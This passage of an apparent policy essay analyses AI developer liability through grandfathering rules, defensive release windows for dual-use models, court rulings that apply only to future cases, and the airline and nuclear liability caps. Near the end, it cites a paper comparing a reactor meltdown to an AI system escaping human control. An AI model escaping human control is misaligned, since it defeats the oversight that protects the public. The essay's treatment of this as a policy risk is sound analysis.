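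The argument applies only to precautions that last. A firm that inspects its tanks for leaks pays for each inspection separately, so it loses no earlier investment when the law demands more of them. An AI developer's lasting precautions are mainly those that went into training the model, such as the choice of data, because changing them may mean training it again. Monitoring, output filters and responses to user reports are ongoing work. Shavell's reasoning might excuse a developer from retraining a carefully trained model, but it would not excuse the developer from hiring the $20 million monitoring team. A timetable that simply reduces damages excuses the developer from both.

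The argument also depends on the type of liability. Under negligence or regulation, a court or agency sets a standard, which may be wasteful for older products. Under strict liability, the firm itself weighs the cost of replacing an old device against the harm that replacement would prevent. If the cost is greater, the firm keeps the device and pays for the accidents. Shavell concludes that there is no case for grandfathering under strict liability, where it could only weaken the incentive to take care. He accepts Kaplow and others' objection to relief under strict liability, but considers it misleading when the law sets a standard.

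Even under negligence, the legislature may not need to write an exemption. Shavell expects a court to excuse a refinery for not installing a new safety device if it already had a good one and the new one would not have made it much safer. A developer could defend an older model the same way. The defence would be weaker if the developer had never taken any precautions, because the new safeguard would then bring its full benefit. Even then, an exemption is sometimes justified, because adding a safeguard late can cost more than designing it in.

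Exemptions can also last too long. The US Clean Air Act exempted power plants built before 1970 from the stricter standards for new ones, with no end date. Shavell reported in 2008 that many of these plants were still running and produced most of the air pollution from power generation. Old equipment becomes more expensive to maintain while new pollution controls improve, so the reason for the exemption weakens over time. Shavell would have set a time limit on the exemption or made owners show why they still needed it.

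### Releasing early to escape the new rule

Grandfathering gives firms a reason to hurry. Shavell expects some to enter a business sooner to qualify for the exemption, and Kaplow notes that a delay can lead firms to bring investments forward. A rule that grandfathers models by release date gives developers the same reason to hurry.

Suppose that developers are fully liable for models released from 1 January 2028 and not liable for earlier ones. In October 2027, a developer has a model that would cause $60 million of harm a year for two years. Another five months of testing would halve the harm but move the release to March. If the developer releases the tested model in March, it will pay $60 million in damages over the two years. If it releases the untested model in December, it will pay nothing, although the model will cause $120 million of harm. The developer therefore saves $60 million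 in damages by releasing the more dangerous version. It also avoids the cost of the tests and gains extra months of sales.

A conduct rule would weaken this incentive, because ignoring later reports of harm would still count against the developer. A release rule can also discourage improvements to models that are already exempt. Shavell gives the example of a factory that decides not to build a staff cafeteria because major building work would end its exemption. Under the EU directive, a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new law, so a developer might hesitate to retrain a model even to make it safer. A legislature could avoid this by specifying that safety fixes do not end an exemption.

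How long exempt models stay in use depends on who holds the copies. Many developers keep their models on their own servers and give customers online access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that a developer can monitor such a model, cut off users or withdraw it. The developer also has commercial reasons to move customers to newer models, which the new law would cover. These exempt models should therefore mostly disappear within a few years without legislative action.

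Open-weight models are different because anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run copies on their own computers. A clinic could still be using an exempt 2027 model in 2035, much as utilities kept their old coal plants. If the legislature ended the exemption in 2030, people the model injured afterwards could sue, but the developer would have no reliable way to repair or remove the copies already in use. Liability for open-weight models therefore has to influence the developer before release, which is also when a rule based on release dates encourages it to hurry.

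### A head start against attackers

Time to prepare can be valuable when only one side gets it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. "Dual-use" means that the same AI can help either of them. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one to break in.

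A policymaker in this model chooses a defensive window, a period in which the bank can use the AI and the attacker can't, and how much of the harm from a break-in the bank must pay for. The window gives the bank time to repair flaws before any attack begins, and liability determines how hard the bank works during that time.

Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability. A bank that is liable for more of the harm searches harder for security flaws. The attacker then expects flaws to disappear sooner, and so hurries to find one first. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving from half to full liability leads the bank to spend another $10 million on security. That spending would prevent $15 million of expected harm if the attacker carried on as before. If the attacker speeds up, it might prevent only $7 million, and the extra liability would cost $3 million more than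 it saved.

A longer window reduces this problem because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is shut out. Gans therefore finds that liability should stay the same or rise as the window lengthens, and that full liability is best when the window is long enough. But a longer window also makes everyone else wait longer for a useful technology. If wider access is valuable enough, a shorter window with weaker liability may be the better policy. Depending on how these effects compare, the policymaker may withhold the AI, release it in stages or release it to everyone at once.

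In Gans's model, the longer the bank has had to prepare, the stronger the case for making it pay damages in full, so the model offers little support for a long grace period followed by a low cap on damages.

Project Glasswing provides evidence from a real defensive window. In April 2026, Anthropic used the programme to give a small group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, while the number exploited did not change.

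These results support the idea that defenders can use a head start. The programme did not test the effect of liability, because it did not change what the firms would owe after a break-in. Anthropic also chose which firms took part, and the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk adds that publishing a fix does not mean that users installed it.

A window is also less useful if attackers can find a substitute. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, comparable to Anthropic's restricted model. Mosk cites a US government test of the ability to exploit flaws in which Anthropic's model scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. So the window may have kept attackers from using the best tool but still left them with good ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* accounts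 for such substitutes in its model of AI release, and for whether the chosen defenders actually use the AI.

The main limit of Gans's analysis here is that it makes the bank liable, not the company that built the AI. The bank is more like the clinic than the clinic's supplier. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) does model the AI company's decision. It argues that defenders need a head start because giving both sides the same AI speeds up attackers more, since attackers only need a working exploit while defenders must build and test a repair. Early release to defenders was the company's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the simulated scenarios, though the inputs came partly from language models' estimates. The paper leaves to later work how to align the company's private costs of delay with the public interest, which liability might help to do.

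Gans also assumes that the bank starts with little exposure to attack and faces an opponent who reacts. Much downstream harm involves no opponent. If a model gives the wrong dose for children, nobody rushes to cause more overdoses before the developer corrects it, so Gans's reason for stopping short of full liability does not apply.

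## Can a court change liability law for the future only?

A state's highest court can usually limit a change in tort law to future events. By default, though, the new rule also applies to past events, including those in the case being decided, so a firm that loses the case pays damages under a standard that no court had announced when the firm acted.

*MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, the case that made manufacturers liable to people they had no contract with, worked this way. Buick sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed, injuring him. Nearly six years after the sale, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) held for New York's highest court that Buick had owed MacPherson a duty to make the car carefully. The chief judge dissented, objecting that the court had never extended a seller's liability so far.

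Cardozo did not set a start date for the ruling. He presented it as an application of an old principle, which his court had first used against the seller of a mislabelled poison and later against the makers of a scaffold and a coffee urn. A judge who treats a new duty as existing law does not need to explain a transition to it.

### Four places to draw the line

Sixteen years later, Cardozo was on the U.S. Supreme Court when it had to decide whether a state court could do the opposite. A railway had charged a Montana oil company to ship fuel as if a gallon weighed 7.4 pounds, when it weighed at most 6.6. State regulators lowered the rate, and the company sued for the excess it had paid between 1926 and 1928. A 1921 ruling by Montana's highest court allowed such refunds. The same court now called that ruling a mistake it would not follow in future, but still awarded the refund because the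 ruling had been the law when the fuel was shipped.

In *Great Northern Railway Co. v. Sunburst Oil & Refining Co*, the railway argued that the federal Constitution forbade a court to reject a rule for future cases while still applying it to the case being decided. Cardozo (1932) answered that the Constitution "has no voice upon the subject", and that each state could choose whether a change in its own case law applied retroactively or only to the future.

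In *Molitor v. Kaneland*, the Illinois Supreme Court changed tort law for future accidents but made an exception for the plaintiff. A school bus crash in March 1958 had injured 14 children, and one of them, Thomas Molitor, sued the school district. School districts in Illinois had been immune from such suits since a ruling in 1898. In May 1959 the court abolished the immunity without limiting the change to later accidents. School boards and park authorities asked to be heard, and that December the court issued a revised opinion that applied the new rule only to Thomas and to accidents from then on.

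The court accepted that immunity does not make bus drivers careless, but it reasoned that districts had relied on immunity when they bought too little insurance, and had probably not investigated accidents they never expected to pay for. Thomas's district was a poor example of this reliance, because it carried insurance of $20,000 per injured person. He had deliberately left the insurance out of his complaint so that the court would have to rule on the immunity itself.

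Minnesota's highest court went further. Jeffrey Spanel, aged five, had been hurt on a defective slide in his kindergarten classroom. Justice James Otis (1962), in *Spanel v. Mounds View School Dist. No. 621*, announced that immunity would end only for wrongs committed after the legislature's next regular session, so Jeffrey got nothing. Otis conceded that this might seem unfair, but thought it worse to take away a defence that schools and towns had been entitled to rely on. They needed time to buy insurance and set up routine accident investigations.

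In one California case, whether a new liability rule applied to a lawsuit depended on the stage the lawsuit had reached. In 1968 Nga Li turned left across the path of a taxi that was going too fast through a yellow light. Both drivers were negligent, and under the old rule Li could recover nothing because she was partly at fault. *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (Sullivan, 1975) replaced that rule with one that reduces a victim's damages in proportion to her fault. The new rule applied to Li and to every case whose trial had not begun when the decision became final, no matter when the accident had happened. It did not apply to other cases already tried and on appeal, unless an appeal court ordered a new trial for some other reason.

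The approaches would divide the victims of one AI model differently. Suppose the girl from the fever-medicine example is hurt in May 2028, and in June 2031 her state's highest court holds for the first time that a developer can be liable to a deployer's customers. By then, a boy hurt in 2029 is waiting for his trial, and a second girl has appealed after losing her trial in 2030. A baby is hurt in September 2031, before the legislature's next session ends.

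| Approach | The girl whose case it is | The boy awaiting trial | The second girl, on appeal | The baby hurt after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MacPherson* (no date) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| *Molitor* | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| *Spanel* | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| *Li* | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

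### What happened after *Spanel*

Otis had invited the legislature to prepare for the change, and it responded within six months. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 798* (1963) restored immunity until the end of that year. From 1964 it made cities and counties liable, but capped damages at $50,000 for an injured person, $25,000 for a death and $300,000 in total for everyone hurt in a single event. An injured person also had to notify the authority in writing, normally within 30 days.

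School districts, the kind of defendant Jeffrey had sued, were to stay immune until 1968 unless they bought insurance, but legislators then postponed that date. The immunity ends in 1970 in the 1965 edition of the Minnesota Statutes' *Tort Liability, Political Subdivisions*, and in July 1974 in the 1974 edition. By then a district had to insure itself if cover cost no more than $1.50 per pupil a year, so many injured pupils may have been able to claim compensation. Even so, an immunity that the judges meant to end in 1963 survived in some form for eleven more years.

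Missouri's highest court tried something similar in 1977, giving the state legislature eleven months to act. According to *Municipal Tort Liability*, legislators restored immunity except where a public body had bought insurance.

A court that sets a future date therefore gives the losing side time to lobby. Developers with large policy teams could use that time better than school districts did. After *Molitor*, the Illinois legislature restored immunity for several kinds of public body. But legislatures can also intervene without a delay, as California's did when it suspended claims against public bodies after a ruling that had set no future date.

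Otis also had a good reason to want the legislature involved. A court can pick the date when liability begins, but it can't easily write a liability cap, a notice period or an insurance requirement. Minnesota's legislature wrote all three.

### Objections to future-only rulings

A court's power to make law comes from deciding disputes. Anything it says beyond what the decision needs is dictum, which later courts may follow but don't have to. The Illinois court gave this as one reason for letting Thomas Molitor benefit from its new rule, which would have been dictum if he had lost. Otis admitted that most of his opinion in the Minnesota case was dictum. That made little practical difference there, because the judges were unanimous and the legislature believed they would do what they said. It would matter more if a divided court announced a future rule for AI developers and then gained new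 members before the rule took effect.

Future-only rulings also treat similar victims differently. *Molitor* seemed to give Thomas a claim but deny one to the other children burned on the same bus, and two lower courts dismissed their suits. The Illinois Supreme Court reinstated the suits in 1962 because the families had shared the cost of Thomas's appeal, everyone involved had treated it as a test case, and his name had been chosen arbitrarily. Its decision did not help other people hurt before December 1959. Sullivan acknowledged the same unfairness in *Li*, and quoted an earlier description of the lucky parties as "chance beneficiaries" whose good fortune was an insignificant drawback.

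The court accepted that drawback to preserve the incentive to challenge bad rules, since few people will pay for an appeal that brings them nothing even if they win. Otis quoted a reply from the *Harvard Law Review* that businesses facing the same question repeatedly would still find an appeal worthwhile. But that argument fits AI developers much better than the people their models hurt. A developer will face more lawsuits and can settle any that seem likely to set a bad precedent, while the girl's family has one claim and needs $3 million for her care.

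A *Molitor* rule would solve the problem for the family that appeals, but not for a group of families with similar pending suits, such as those now suing OpenAI in San Francisco. Each would want its own case to be the one that made the law. The *Li* approach would let every family whose trial had not started benefit.

### The *Chevron Oil* test and what remains of it

In *Chevron Oil Co v Huson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court gave federal courts a test for when a civil ruling should not apply retroactively. Huson, a worker on an offshore drilling rig, hurt his back in 1965 and sued just over two years later. His suit was in time under the law as courts then understood it. While it was pending, the Court decided in another case that state law governed such injuries, and Louisiana law allowed only one year to sue. The Court refused to apply the shorter limit to Huson, so here a future-only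 rule helped the injured person.

The test has three parts. The court asks whether its decision sets a new principle, either by overruling clear precedent that people may have relied on or by settling a new question in a way earlier law did not clearly foreshadow. It considers whether applying the decision to past events would advance or hinder the rule's purpose. It also weighs how unfair it would be to apply the decision to those events.

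The test did not last long in federal law. Shannon (2003), in *The Retroactive and Prospective Application of Judicial Decisions*, traces the start of its decline to *American Trucking Associations v. Smith* (1990). The U.S. Supreme Court then ended most of its remaining use in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). Virginia had taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of retired state employees. After the Court held a similar Michigan tax unlawful, 421 retirees asked Virginia for refunds, and its courts used the *Chevron Oil* test to refuse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that once the Court applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, every court must apply that rule to all cases still open, whenever the events took place.

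This would rule out the *Molitor* approach for federal law. It may still allow the *Spanel* approach, in which even the winning party gets nothing. A federal appeals court read it that way in *Glazner v. Glazner* (2003). Dissenting in *Harper et al. v. Virginia Department of Taxation*, O'Connor (1993) defended the old test and warned of the bills states would face.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with Thomas and attacked future-only rulings as "the handmaid of judicial activism". He argued that, on the traditional view, judges say what the law is and legislatures say what it will be. He also thought that judges overrule precedents more readily when they can spare people the consequences. If he is right about that, a ban on future-only rulings could sometimes protect developers, because a judge might decline to create a new liability that would expose a whole industry to claims for past injuries.

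*Harper* has a limited effect on AI developers because tort law is mostly state law. Thomas did not restrict whatever freedom state courts have to limit the retroactive effect of their own rulings, and several still use the *Chevron Oil* factors. In 1977, Ohio's highest court made companies strictly liable for defective products that they sold but did not manufacture. In *DiCenzo v. A-Best Products* (2008), it used the factors to hold that the 1977 ruling did not cover a supplier's earlier sales of asbestos products. Because a court can limit a ruling long after making it, developers may not know for decades how far back a new liability goes.

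English judges have been more cautious. In *Spectrum Plus* (2005), a bank claimed the right to be paid first from money owed to an insolvent company. It relied on a 1979 High Court decision that lenders had followed for a quarter of a century when drafting contracts. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, overruled that decision. The bank asked the judges to change the law only for later contracts. They did not rule out doing so in an exceptional case, but held that this was not one. The bank lost its priority, even though it had relied on the old law far more deliberately than an Illinois school district that had never bought enough insurance.

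### When knowledge changes instead of the law

A company can also face a new standard under unchanged law if a court judges an old product by what scientists have learned since. New Jersey's highest court took opposite positions on this within two years.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them. The companies replied that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. The court rejected this defence. It reasoned that strict liability concerns the product's safety, not the maker's conduct, and that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices. It also thought liability for unknown dangers would encourage companies to invest in safety research, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

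Critics objected that no company can warn of a danger that is impossible to discover. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a woman's teeth had turned grey because she took an antibiotic as a small child. This time the court held that a manufacturer's duty to warn generally depends on what it knew or should have known at the time, and it limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But the court made the manufacturer prove that the information was not available, because the manufacturer was in a better position to know.

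Kaplow's argument about hidden dangers supports *Beshada*. The argument is weaker when no affordable research would have found the danger, because liability then adds to the company's costs without making anyone safer. *Feldman* also preserves much of the incentive to do research, because "should have known" covers whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. The EU has a similar defence for undiscoverable defects.

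For AI, the burden of proof may matter more than the choice between the two cases. A developer holds the test results, user reports and internal discussions that show what it knew, and an outsider could spend years trying to obtain them. In the fever-medicine example, the developer could have found the wrong doses by asking its model a few hundred questions about children before release, so its defence under *Feldman* would probably fail. It would have a better defence if the failure appeared only after clinics began combining the model with software that did not exist in 2027.

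### A first ruling against a model developer

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have issued a future-only ruling on AI liability. Courts have had little occasion to, because such rulings usually come from the highest state courts, and the current suits are still before trial judges. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway applied Florida product liability law to events that had ended in February 2024, without setting a later start date.

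Suppose the girl's case reaches a state's highest court, and the developer asks the court to exempt models already on the market. Under the *Chevron Oil* factors, the developer's chances would depend on the kind of liability the court was creating.

If the court held only that developers owe a duty of reasonable care to the customers of deployers, the developer would have a weak argument for applying the ruling only to future cases. Developers have no earlier ruling that made them immune, as Illinois schools did. The closest thing is *MacPherson*, where Buick had bought the bad wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company and Cardozo expressly left open whether the maker of a component could be liable to the final user. Courts have since held component makers liable in many cases, so a negligence ruling against a developer would be foreseeable. Contracts that make the clinic cover the developer's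 losses would also suggest that the developer expected to be sued.

The argument for a future-only ruling would be stronger if the court made developers strictly liable. Many courts have treated information as outside product liability, and courts have disagreed about whether software is covered. A developer could therefore plausibly say that it set its prices and bought its insurance assuming it would pay only for harm caused by carelessness. Applying the new rule to earlier injuries would help compensate those victims, but a ruling in 2031 can't make a developer test more carefully in 2027, except to the extent that the developer already expected such a ruling.

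Even then, the court would have to consider what the developer would have done differently. The developer could plausibly say that it would have bought more insurance, which was enough in *Molitor*. Saying that it would have tested better is much less attractive, because that would mean admitting it took less care when it thought someone else would bear the cost.

The court would also have to say whether its date referred to the model's release or to the injury. In *Molitor*, "future occurrences" was clear enough because in a bus crash the careless act and the injury come seconds apart. But an open-weight model released in 2027 might injure someone in 2035. If the date referred to the injury, a ruling in 2031 would make the developer strictly liable for a model it had released four years earlier and could no longer recall. If the date referred to the release, as in the Ohio asbestos case,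 the person injured in 2035 could not use the new rule.

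## What happened when young industries had their liability capped?

In the two cases with the longest records, the caps remained for decades after the industries had matured. Governments agreed in 1929 to cap what an international airline owed an injured passenger, and the cap largely disappeared only in the 1990s. The US Congress capped the liability of nuclear power plants in 1957. That cap is now far higher, and the law behind it runs until the end of 2065.

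Opponents of heavy AI liability sometimes cite such protections as a reason for American technological success. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) argues that innovative technologies very often had limited exposure to lawsuits, and its examples include Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers. A list of successes can't show that the protection caused them. Aviation offers a rough test because the cap covered only some flights.

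### Seventy years of airline caps

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 set common rules for international flights. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of Sept. 1, 1983* (1985), its more important aim was to limit airlines' liability so that a "fledgling" industry could attract capital. The limit was 125,000 gold francs per passenger, or about $8,300. In exchange, courts presumed the airline was at fault, so a dead passenger's family did not have to prove carelessness. The airline escaped liability only if it showed it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage. The cap did not apply if the airline had committed wilful misconduct. The United States joined in 1934 at President Roosevelt's request, as *A 73-Year Odyssey* (2002) recounts.

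The Convention had no mechanism for raising the cap, so every increase needed a new agreement. The first, the Hague Protocol of 1955, doubled the limit to 250,000 francs, or about $16,600 (text reproduced in the East German gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1959). The United States had wanted a higher limit and did not ratify the Protocol for decades.

In November 1965, the US government gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention in six months. It withdrew the notice two days before the deadline, after 34 airlines agreed to a limit of $75,000 per passenger on journeys to, from or through the United States. All but three of them also agreed to pay up to that limit regardless of fault. McGilchrist, in *Notices in the Passenger Ticket*, describes this deal, the Montreal Agreement, as what the US government demanded in return for staying.

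No legislature had to ratify the deal, because the Warsaw Convention let an airline and a passenger agree on a higher limit by "special contract" (quoted in *Lockerbie Air Disaster*). The airlines changed the terms of their tickets. The United States also insisted that tickets state the limit in ten-point type. The U.S. Department of Justice (1987) later argued that an airline that didn't comply should lose the cap, but the Supreme Court rejected that view in 1989.

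The $75,000 limit did not rise with prices, so families increasingly had reason to argue that an airline's conduct took it outside the cap. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines flight that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. A jury found wilful misconduct by the airline, which removed the limit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of Sept. 1, 1983* (1993). The finding became final only in December 1991, when the Supreme Court declined to review it.

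Airlines then began to give up the cap themselves. Japan's carriers went first, in 1992. In 1995 the International Air Transport Association, facing pressure from the US government and the prospect of European legislation, drew up an agreement for airlines elsewhere to do the same. In 1997 the European Union passed a regulation that made unlimited liability compulsory for its own airlines. An airline could not avoid paying the first 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (about $135,000 at the time) by showing that it had been careful.

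Governments wrote this arrangement into a new treaty, the Montreal Convention of 1999, which has two tiers:

- Up to 100,000 Special Drawing Rights, the airline pays for a passenger's proven losses whether or not it was careless.
- Above that amount there is no cap, but the airline can avoid paying if it proves that it was not negligent or that a third party was solely to blame.

The treaty also requires a review every five years. If prices have risen by more than 10 per cent, the first-tier threshold rises too, unless a majority of member states object. The threshold has been 151,880 Special Drawing Rights, or roughly $200,000, since 28 December 2024.

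Families with large losses gained, but the sum that an airline owed regardless of fault had fallen by almost two thirds in real terms, since the $75,000 of 1966 was worth about $385,000 in 1999. Under a similar rule for AI, the family of the girl who received the wrong dose would collect the first $200,000 of her $3 million in care without proving carelessness. The developer would owe the other $2.8 million unless it proved that it had been careful.

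The Warsaw Convention's liability cap never applied to purely domestic flights, so the family of someone killed flying from New York to Chicago sued under state law. Some states capped damages for wrongful death, but there was no national limit. American domestic aviation still grew greatly, so airlines in general did not need the Warsaw cap to survive. The cap may have mattered more on international routes, where a crash could lead to suits under several countries' laws.

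### How owners replaced the government in nuclear power

Insurers had more trouble with nuclear power. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists four obstacles: losses could be catastrophic, nobody could predict them credibly, there were few reactors to spread the risk across, and those few would bring in little premium income. In 1957 the whole insurance industry could offer $60 million of cover. Power companies and their suppliers indicated they would probably stay out of the business without a limit on liability.

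The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the owner of a large reactor to buy that $60 million of insurance. The federal government promised up to $500 million more per accident (an indemnity), and nobody owed victims anything beyond the total of $560 million. In 1966 Congress made it easier to bring a claim after a serious release of radiation by requiring the industry to waive most of its defences, which in effect made it strictly liable.

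Congress began to reduce the government's share in 1965 by taking a dollar off the indemnity for each extra dollar of private insurance. The 1975 amendments went much further by adding a second layer of coverage, which reactor owners would fund only after an accident, through payments called retrospective premiums. If the damage exceeded the private insurance, every owner of a large reactor would pay an equal share of the excess, up to $5 million per reactor, regardless of whose plant had failed.

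Each newly licensed reactor therefore reduced what the government might have to pay by $5 million. The 80th large reactor was licensed in November 1982, bringing the total from these $5 million payments to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this reached $560 million and ended the government's indemnity for large reactors.

| Date | Private insurance | Owed by reactor owners after an accident | Federal indemnity | Total cap | Total in 2019 dollars |
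|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million | $5 billion |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.1 billion | None | $7.3 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15 billion | None | $15.5 billion | About $12 billion |

The Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for US nuclear accidents, staged liability according to the industry's growth instead of the calendar. Reactor owners took over the risk from taxpayers only as there were more owners to share it. But this did nothing for victims, because the cap stayed at $560 million for 25 years while inflation removed about 70 per cent of its value.

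Congress improved victims' position in 1988 by raising the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor and requiring adjustments for inflation. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the figure as a compromise between compensating victims and overburdening the industry. The total across all reactors has since fallen in real terms because fewer reactors contribute.

Under the current rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, owners would pay up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. A 5 per cent surcharge could bring the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion. Owners would not have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so their full payments could take more than six years. Households near a plant can't rely on their own policies in the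 meantime, because American property and liability insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

Lawmakers expected the Act to last ten years, according to the economist Anthony Heyes in the magazine Regulation (2002). They have since extended it repeatedly, as they have extended protections for spaceflight and terrorism insurance. A 2021 draft of the report by Arceneaux and colleagues recommended ten more years. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, to 31 December 2065. Expiry would mainly affect new reactors, because reactors already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate.

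The private insurance layer has worked well on a small scale. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that families later returned several thousand dollars they had not needed. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well below that layer's limit.

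No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how quickly owners would pay or how many could afford to. The second layer might also be too small. Licensees' own risk studies put the off-site costs of the most severe accidents at between $6 billion and $57 billion, depending on the plant, and the Congressional Research Service cites media reports that Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If a single American reactor caused that much damage, the industry's money would cover less than a fifth of it. Congress has committed to consider further compensation, but not to any particular amount or source of funds.

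### What the nuclear cap is worth

A liability cap benefits a reactor owner every year, even without an accident, because the owner doesn't have to insure against losses above the cap. That extra insurance has no market price, so economists have had to estimate one.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, valued the subsidy from the liability cap at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments. They estimated the probability of accidents of every size, then calculated the expected losses above the cap. To estimate the probabilities, they fitted a curve to the premium for the first $160 million of cover, which reflects how likely insurers think ordinary accidents are, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident.

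Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on that article, found that it had misread the insurance contract. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that insurers paid only for accidents costing up to $160 million. In fact insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The correct equation is

∫₁¹⁶⁰ q f(q) dq + 160 ∫₁₆₀^∞ f(q) dq = 0.28

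Here *q* is the damage in millions of dollars and *f(q)* describes how likely damage of that size is in a year. The first term covers smaller accidents, and the second covers larger ones, on each of which insurers pay $160 million. Together they must equal $280,000, the part of the annual premium that pays for claims. Dubin and Rothwell leave out the second term and attribute the whole premium to smaller accidents, which makes accidents look more likely than insurers believed. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, give corrected values of $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million after them.

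The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimates the subsidy from the liability cap using engineering studies rather than insurance premiums. It combines accident probabilities for a power station in Virginia with estimates of the damage from a radioactive release near Philadelphia. With the cap at about $10 billion, it puts the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, or less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant.

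These estimates differ partly because they are based on different caps, but mainly because they use different probabilities for accidents that have never happened in the United States. Even for the higher caps in force since 1988, the largest estimate is more than 35 times the smallest.

None of the three estimates is solid. The Congressional Budget Office describes an accident that would cause $500 billion of damage and happen three times in every 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year, not $600,000. The office warns against treating its figure as precise. The corrected academic estimate is based on a probability of 8 in 10 million per year for an accident costing at least $10 billion. Even if every such accident cost $500 billion, the expected loss would be only $400,000 a year, far below the estimated $2.3 million.

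Heyes came to distrust both academic estimates, including the one he had co-written. He explained in Regulation that the method assumes someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and prices it correctly, but "no such person exists". He thought the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Rothwell later questioned whether there is a direct subsidy at all. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reports his argument that without the Act a company would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets. The public would then receive less than under the Act. This is a good argument for requiring a shared fund but a weaker one for the cap, because Congress could require the fund and still leave an owner's remaining assets open to claims.

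### What a shared pool does to safety

A pool in which everyone pays the same gives each member little reason to be safer than the others. If there are 100 reactors, an owner who makes one of them safer prevents only about a hundredth of the accidents that could trigger a payment.

Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated how liability payments might affect when nuclear plant owners installed safety equipment. After Three Mile Island, regulators told owners to install new systems, such as computer displays for operators, but set no common deadline. Owners had a reason to wait because the equipment was getting cheaper. In the model, an owner facing a $5 million payment would wait 3.81 years, and raising the payment to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.58 years. If owners who had installed the system received a 30 per cent discount on the $65 million,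 the wait fell to 1.65 years.

These simulated results depend on assumptions about the probability of an accident and the benefit of the equipment, but they suggest that charging members according to their risk can matter more than making the pool larger. American nuclear insurers already based premiums on risk in the first layer, where a plant's safety record could lower its premium by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent. In the 1980s, Congress considered allowing different payments in the second layer, but the 1988 law set one maximum for every large reactor.

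There is little hard evidence that the cap itself made nuclear plants less safe. Heyes thinks it is clear in principle that a cap weakens the incentive for safety, but adds that an accident would still cost the owner an enormous sum in damage to its own plant, and that regulators limit how far an owner can skimp on safety. A company whose AI model gives a child the wrong dose does not lose a billion-dollar plant, and no regulator with comparable powers inspects its work. A cap could therefore weaken an AI developer's safety incentives more than a reactor owner's.

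### How far AI resembles either industry

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) treat nuclear power as the most direct parallel for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. They compare a reactor meltdown to an AI system escaping human control, and suggest that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices, with liability caps as an incentive to take part. They accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI, and note that capping liability does not limit the harm itself.

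The nuclear model is awkward to copy if developers are meant to pay for downstream harm. Price-Anderson makes the reactor's operator provide the money for compensation, and the operator's cover also protects the companies that designed and supplied the plant. In the fever-medicine example, the clinic is closest to the operator and the developer is closest to the supplier, so a faithful copy would have clinics insure the developer. Kierans and colleagues want developers to be responsible even when other people misuse their models, so their version would have to put the developer in the operator's place.

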